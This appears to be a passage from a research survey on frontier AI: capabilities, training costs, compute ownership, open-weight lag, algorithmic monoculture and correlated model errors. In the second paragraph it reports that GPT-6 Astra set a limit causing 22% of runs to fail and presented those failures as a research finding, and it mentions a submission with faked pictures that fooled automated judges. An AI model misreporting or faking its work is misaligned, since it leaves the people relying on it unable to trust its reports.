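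Memorisation cannot explain the mathematical results of 2026, because nobody had written down the proofs. It also does not fit a test in which Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

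There is stronger evidence that the models' capabilities are uneven. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that both models also fell short of the standard for employees.

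Such results can make models look more limited than they are. Epoch AI had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks were partly selected for being too hard. The models' weaknesses have also changed. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden, and he found no major factual errors. But the first version was joyless and the second childish, and the model did not identify either problem until he complained, after which it fixed them within minutes.

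This pattern fits the finding by Hong and colleagues that models do better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that require judgement. A computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives developers an automatic reward for training, but few such checks exist for taste. On the Remote Labor Index, automated judges overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. One of its submissions was a 3D model with faked pictures, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model.

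The objection about memorised tests therefore fails for the strongest results, and the range of projects that Fable 5.2 can complete shows that its abilities are not narrow. The objection about transfer remains open. A model could be good at nearly everything because it learned a general way of solving problems, or because its developers trained it on nearly everything. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the common factor, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data. Which explanation is right affects how long broad progress can last. In the contingent world, where the second explanation holds, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and progress across many fields continues only while they can afford it.

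## Who has the resources to build the largest models

If developers have to pay for each improvement separately, progress depends on who can pay. People often conflate the cost of one training run, the cost of the research before it, ownership of chips and data centres, and market share. A company can be strong on one and weak on another. For example, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), but it owns very few of the chips it uses.

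| | Recent estimate by Epoch AI | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | $490 million | Grok 4, released in 2025 |
| A year's compute for research and training | $5 billion, about a tenth of it for final training runs | OpenAI, 2024 |
| Chip ownership | 71% of the world's AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together, end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue | $105 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic together, August 2026 |

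### The training run

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. Outsiders often work out such costs from the training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

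Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, a utilisation of 15–35% in pretraining and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip per hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, GPT-3's training run would cost about $700,000 on these chips, and a run of 10^26 operations about $225 million. Across both ranges, the larger run could cost from $120 million to $560 million, so an outside estimate gives little more than the order of magnitude.

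In 2024, Epoch AI found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Growth now looks slower. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*. The most expensive run on the chart cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, compared with about 18 times if costs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year. However, the data cover only some models, and the leading companies no longer publish the details needed to estimate costs, so another run may have cost more.

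### The research before the run

Before the final training run, a company tests ideas on models of several sizes, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI's spending with that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and training | Share spent on final runs |
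|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For every dollar OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent more than nine on other research computing. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of models, Hailuo, and leaving that family out would lower the share to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

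AI developers also have expenses other than compute. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for training and research, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

Those amounts are already out of date. Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending, which includes the cost of serving customers, equals the cost of about 20 Grok 4 training runs.

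### Chips and data centres

Researchers compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. By this measure, the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index.

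Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at that time, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of these companies also rent chips to others, so a list of owners differs a lot from a list of users. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of use, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source of chips |
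|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

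Together the five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 36% of the world's AI computing power. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate judgement that their combined share was probably under half, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are growing. The rest of the world's chips are used for purposes such as running other companies' models, recommending videos and placing advertisements.

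The developers also depend on one another. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own laboratory, DeepMind, and SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

### Revenue and market share

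Market share is the hardest of the four to measure. Google and Meta earn much of their return on AI through search and advertising, and neither discloses how much, so revenue from selling AI is only a partial measure. According to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, by which time Anthropic had nearly caught up with OpenAI. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as those two.

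Revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use a company's models, especially if the company publishes the weights. Anyone can then run the models without paying the developer, and a cloud company that hosts them may keep the income.

### Why the costs concentrate

A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model. If a run costs $490 million, that comes to $490 per customer with a million customers and $4.90 with a hundred million. Data centres have a similar cost structure. A one-gigawatt data centre typically costs $38 billion to build and then $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

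Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, as with other software, but running it is expensive. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving customers that year to earn $4.5 billion. Economies of scale are therefore weaker than for a word processor, and a small company can compete on price by running someone else's open-weight model instead of training its own.

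Many experiments fail, which adds to the advantage of large companies. A company at the frontier does not know in advance which ideas will work at scale, so it has to try many, and one that can afford only a few may miss the best. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, the cost of pretraining research has grown exponentially, and most of it comes from experiments rather than final runs.

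Successful products then help pay for the next model. Developers can also learn from users' questions where their models fail, although they do not publish enough to show how much this helps. There is some evidence that conversations with a strong model are valuable to competitors. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Developers also pay for other data, as Amazon did in May 2025 when it signed a licensing agreement with the New York Times to train on its articles.

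People with the right experience are scarce and expensive. In its 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of development cost to research staff and only 2–6% to energy. By May 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million. Universities have no comparable income from which to pay researchers.

All this favours companies that are already large but does not make them secure. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. To recover that money, its annual revenue would also have to reach hundreds of billions. By the third quarter it was making an operating loss again. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out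 that the largest developers now plan infrastructure that costs far more than they earn in profit. Their position therefore depends partly on investors and lenders.

### Universities and industry

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues warned of a "loss in accessibility". Deep learning had spread quickly partly because researchers shared their code and data and could repeat each other's experiments. Foundation models had begun to reverse this openness. Few researchers could use GPT-3, and most could not afford to train even a model like BERT. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that academics could learn a lot from small models where scale improved results only slightly. But researchers had seen learning from the prompt only in large models, so those without access to one could not study it.

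Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022 that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had risen more than 300,000-fold in about a decade. Over the same period, the share of these large-scale results that came from academia had fallen from around 60% to almost nothing.

There is also a divide between universities. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the 50 top-ranked universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences and crowded out lower-ranked universities. Companies collaborated mostly with elite universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, particularly on foundation models.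 Many academics had turned to studying and adapting models trained by companies.

The AI Index counts notable models by who built them, using a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of 95 notable models from 2025, companies built 87 alone and 5 with universities. Universities built one, and other organisations built two. OpenAI accounted for 19. From 2014 to 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, produced 26 each.

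These counts are approximate. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, and the country totals on Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter are already higher than in the printed version (59 American models instead of 50). The counts also favour expensive models, because a model can qualify as notable by setting a record. But no plausible correction would bring the universities' count close to the companies'.

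The figures describe who builds models, but universities still contribute a great deal to understanding them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, for example, derived their forecasts from 77 public models that other people had trained. Some design questions can also be studied with little hardware. Lourie and colleagues used models with at most 268 million parameters to study where to place a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a stable range. They reached the same answer that the field had taken years to settle on. Three of the team's four members worked at Meta, however, and only one of those three was also at New York University.

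### How fast others catch up

Reaching a level of ability first costs much more than matching it later. In an older projection, the American think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. It expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier while the abilities spread rapidly. The table shows Grok 4's cost falling at that rate and, for comparison, the cost of the most expensive training run doubling every year, which is about its pace since GPT-4.

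| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Cost of the most expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $490 million | $490 million |
| 1 | $123 million | $980 million |
| 3 | $7.8 million | $3.9 billion |
| 5 | $490,000 | $15.7 billion |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because either rate may change. The cost of matching a model can fall even faster. By Denain and Wu's formula, Magic's run that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost roughly $350,000 in computing, excluding the experiments that led to the method.

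The lag between closed and open-weight models indicates how quickly abilities become available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag as the number of days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

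How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its general capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measure of task length and found a lag of 4.4 months, which means that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4–7 months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, down from 6–10 months for earlier models. Epoch AI estimated 6–7 months in October 2026.

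| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmark scores | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

General benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they trailed closed models by 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models train more on material resembling the public tests. The comparisons also cover only released models, so they leave out any stronger ones that companies are still using internally.

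Participants in an October 2020 workshop, summarised by Tamkin and colleagues, suggested that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. This estimate was for reproducing a result, which a competitor can do without releasing the model. Open-weight models took much longer at the time. BLOOM, a public model of about GPT-3's size, appeared roughly two years after GPT-3. By late 2026, open-weight models lagged by less than six months on general benchmarks and by about six to nine months in cybersecurity.

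The short lag is surprising given the difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model only 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can save money by reading the leaders' publications, training on text generated by the leaders' models, or concentrating on something they now know to be possible. If this explains the short lag, followers should spend less on experiments and a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that prediction but Z.ai's do not, and three companies are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

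A short lag therefore doesn't show that many organisations could build a frontier model on their own. Some followers might fall further behind if the leaders published less and stopped competitors from copying their models' answers.

### Fully open models and public computing

An open-weight model gives researchers the finished parameters but often not the means to reproduce them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes such models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. His open-source examples are EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company releases much of the data but not all of it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's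 definition requires.

Full openness allows experiments that open weights alone do not. A researcher can search the training data for a test question, or check when during training an ability appeared, as Baherwani and colleagues did with Pythia's saved checkpoints.

Fully open models are smaller than the leading ones, but careful data selection makes up for some of the difference. OLMo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters, about 1% as many as Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion. Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks. This is generous, since in Stanford HAI's own chart OLMo 3 scored 78.1% on the 2025 edition of AIME and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, which means the open model got three times as many problems wrong. That is still a strong result for a model of its size.

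Public computing offers another way around the cost. A Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code, as BigScience had done with BLOOM in France. But the French supercomputer had close to 2,700 GPUs, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, over 600 times as many and each more powerful. Such programmes can support research on how models work and teach people to build them, but they cannot give academics a frontier model unless governments spend far more.

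### Fewer outside checks

If only a few companies can train the largest models, outsiders who want to verify a safety claim depend on what those companies choose to reveal. In 2020, developers of notable models published their training code about as often as they withheld it. By 2025 they withheld it for 80 of 95 models and released it as open source for 4. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder to reproduce results, audit development and validate safety claims. In 2025, developers most often offered notable models through an API, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

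The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, although the index had also changed by then. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, but IBM was not competing to build the most capable model and had fewer secrets to protect.

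Outside estimates are a poor substitute for disclosure. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 emitted 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Stanford HAI estimated 72,816 tons. When two careful groups differ by a factor of about two on a physical quantity, outsiders have little chance of working out what data a model was trained on or how its developer tested it.

Open-weight models restore some outside scrutiny, since anyone with enough hardware can examine their parameters. But what researchers learn from them may not apply to a closed model with different training, and if a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, months may pass before outsiders can study it in an open one.

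### Fewer companies to oversee

Concentration also makes some kinds of oversight easier. A government that wants to inspect the strongest models has to deal with only about five developers, and it could also act through the cloud companies that rent them chips or the one company that manufactures the chips. If a hundred universities and start-ups could train such models, inspectors could not monitor them all. Participants in the 2020 workshop made the related argument that those at the frontier should set norms for later developers while few others had such models.

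In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months, they would reach the same level in October or November. Governments and software companies can use that time to repair weaknesses, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once developers have published them.

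Oversight that covers only the leading developers therefore misses models that arrive soon afterwards. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, argues that open models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this benefit is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

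Having few companies to oversee helps only if overseers can find out what those companies are doing, and the companies have disclosed less as costs have risen. They also have strong financial reasons to release models quickly. A developer that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute would find it expensive to delay a product by several months for further testing.

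## Failures shared by systems that use the same model

When many organisations use one model, a fault in it can affect all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to systems that are only similar, because they share components such as training data or a foundation model. They introduce "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. This can happen without any algorithm, for example if the hiring managers at every company have the same prejudice.

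Monoculture is also different from market concentration. If a hundred competing firms sold products built on one model, the products would all fail in the same ways, even if no firm had a large market share. A dominant company could also sell several models that make different mistakes. But the two often occur together. Some 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on hiring software from a single vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

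### Three employers and one applicant

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to the same three employers, and each employer's screening system wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Applicants, if errors are independent | Applicants, if all three share a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | 9,000 |
| One | 2,430 | 0 |
| Two | 270 | 0 |
| All three | 10 (0.1%) | 1,000 (10%) |

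Each employer makes 1,000 mistakes in both cases, so no employer would notice a difference by checking its own accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues measure outcome homogenization by dividing the observed share of applicants rejected by every employer by the share expected if errors were independent. Here that is 10% / 0.1%, or 100.

Real systems usually fall between these extremes, because employers can set different cut-offs or add their own data. For two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both are wrong:

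both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two error rates of 10%, this is 1% at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5 and 10% at 1.

The example assumes that an employer has room for everyone who passes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who ends up without a job but not how many people do. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list and hires the runner-up. This is a good objection in hiring, but it is weaker where places are not limited. If several banks use the same faulty fraud detector, a customer can lose access to all of them without anyone else gaining an account.

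### How a more accurate algorithm can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can also hurt the employers. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and each candidate is worth the same to both firms. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with the algorithm. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

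The result needs two conditions:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice.
2. The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

Under the first condition, the firm that hires second has a reason to want its own ranking, since its rival has already taken the top candidate on the shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under their conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if neither used it.

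Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

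| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 2.241 | 2.230 |
| The algorithm | 2.272 | 2.233 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 2.233 each, when they could have had 2.241.

The loss in this example is only 0.4%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing has gone wrong with the algorithm, but it gives little reason to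 expect large losses.

### Experiments on shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. In their experiments on shared training data, they trained simple models on US census records to predict outcomes such as employment, income and health insurance. They either trained the models for every task on the same people's records or trained each model on a separate group's records. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often. Comparisons between racial groups showed little of this effect, so an audit that looked only at groups would have missed it.

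The results for shared foundation models were mixed. The researchers built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some starting from CLIP and others trained on the photographs alone. To their surprise, the classifiers built without CLIP shared failures on the same photographs most often. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the other classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Among the classifiers that used CLIP, those that left its parameters unchanged shared more failures than those that were fine-tuned. The same was true of classifiers built on a language model similar to BERT.

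Products built on the same base model therefore do not always fail together. But these classifiers did different tasks, whereas the three employers in the example all want the same judgement about the same person. Companies that send nearly identical prompts to one unmodified model are much closer to the extreme case.

### Whether better models err more alike

Using models from different developers should help if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked whether they do, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

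| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across different companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

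Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs. They then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If all the employers used a single model, 75% would get none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every exclusion is necessarily a mistake.

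*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to these findings. Two models can fail together just because a question is hard or one wrong answer is tempting. When the researchers accounted for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models shared a blind spot, the questions it affects would be counted as hard, and the shared failures would not appear as excess correlation. The researchers could not determine whether difficulty or shared blind spots explained the failures. When both models fail, a user who asks the second for another opinion gets a wrong answer whichever explanation is right.

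Better models probably do make more similar errors, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the opposite trend on 62 tasks. The errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This result comes from one pair of top models on a small set of tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the leaderboard studies.

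They also make fewer errors, which can matter more than the higher correlation. By the formula above, two models with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong 8.8% of the time. If the error rates fall to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong only 3.1% of the time. But the chance that the second model repeats a given mistake by the first rises from 44% to 62%, so the second model is less useful as a check. Choosing a model from another family may not help much. In tests of 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues found that using different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, down from 9.8%. When they read the models' judgements another way, that rate rose slightly.

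Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, 5.2% of the total, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No system that picks one of the models' answers could have got those problems right. With so few problems, though, a handful of errors in the answer key could account for much of the difference.

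In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If the three are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, since all sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

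### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models can also give similar responses to questions that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how close the vectors were. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

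These percentages exaggerate the similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level Jiang's group had treated as convergence, because they answered the same request. The metaphor about time was also an unusually favourable example, with some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics they tested. But part of the effect remained, since pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer's test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

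Jiang's study had no human answers for comparison. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) gave people and models the same standard creativity tests. Kim and colleagues report that it found the models' answers were much more alike than people's.

Models increasingly say similar things in different words, which could make a user who consults several of them overestimate how many separate ideas they offer. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Models from different providers became more similar when asked for unusual uses of common objects, and the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's requests it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures, including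 vocabulary, sentence structure and formatting. Of the 21 that changed significantly between 2024 and 2026, 14 showed models from different families growing less alike. This is compatible with the first paper's result because Qiu and colleagues also found that the overall meaning of the answers had converged.

### Why models from different companies agree

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists the usual explanations: developers train on overlapping web text, use the same next-token objective and apply similar fine-tuning. Some also train on text generated by a competitor's model, as MiniMax did with Claude's, which could give their own models the same habits.

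Researchers mainly disagree about which stage of training contributes most to the loss of variety. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier research most often attributes the loss to post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences the model already had. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on general instructions and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. The model still showed strong preferences, such as comparing time to a river. Adding one example that called time a sandwich had no effect, and it took five to seven copies to change the answer. Adding a single example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common.

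This is good evidence that pretraining supplies many of the shared habits, though it comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and only five topics. Some of the habits may ultimately come from human writing. In Spiro's study, the models overestimated probabilities on much the same subjects as human forecasters had before ChatGPT, but the comparison covered only five subject areas.

### Dependence on one provider

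The clearest recorded cases of shared failure involve older algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan describe how one firm after another rejected Kyle Behm's job applications. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars who wrote that lenders' converging methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". Judging borrowers in the same way was enough to cause this, even without a shared supplier.

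Using models from two suppliers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. Kim and colleagues found that on HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who compared the models' answers would have detected almost none of the errors they shared.

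Outages are a separate problem from shared model errors and need a different remedy. If a developer's servers fail, every product that relies on its API stops working. A second provider can take over even if its model makes the same mistakes, provided the two do not rent the same data centre. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids the developer's outages but still has all the model's errors.

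### Repairing a shared model once for everybody

A shared model also has an advantage, since its developer can correct a fault once for every product that uses it through an API. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find when every decision comes from one algorithm. If many algorithms interact, investigators may struggle to tell which of them caused an unfair result.

But somebody has to notice the fault first, and agreement between systems can hide it. As a partial solution, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about two statements that cannot both be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one, so testers can detect the error without knowing the right answer. The method misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

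Improving a model overall does not necessarily help the people it fails. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) studied commercial systems in several fields and found that improving individual models did little to reduce the number of people whom every system failed. A repair has to target the shared fault. It also has to reach every copy, which is harder with open-weight models because each user decides whether to install the new version. Updates can spread new faults as quickly as fixes, so developers have reason to release changes to a few customers first.

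## What adapted models inherit from the model they are built on

A fault in a shared model can make many products fail together only if it persists after adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaws in a foundation model, though elsewhere in the same report they said only that AI systems "might" inherit its biases.

The stronger claim is a hypothesis. Whether it holds may depend on the defect, and on whether and how much the adaptation changes the model's parameters.

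### Social bias

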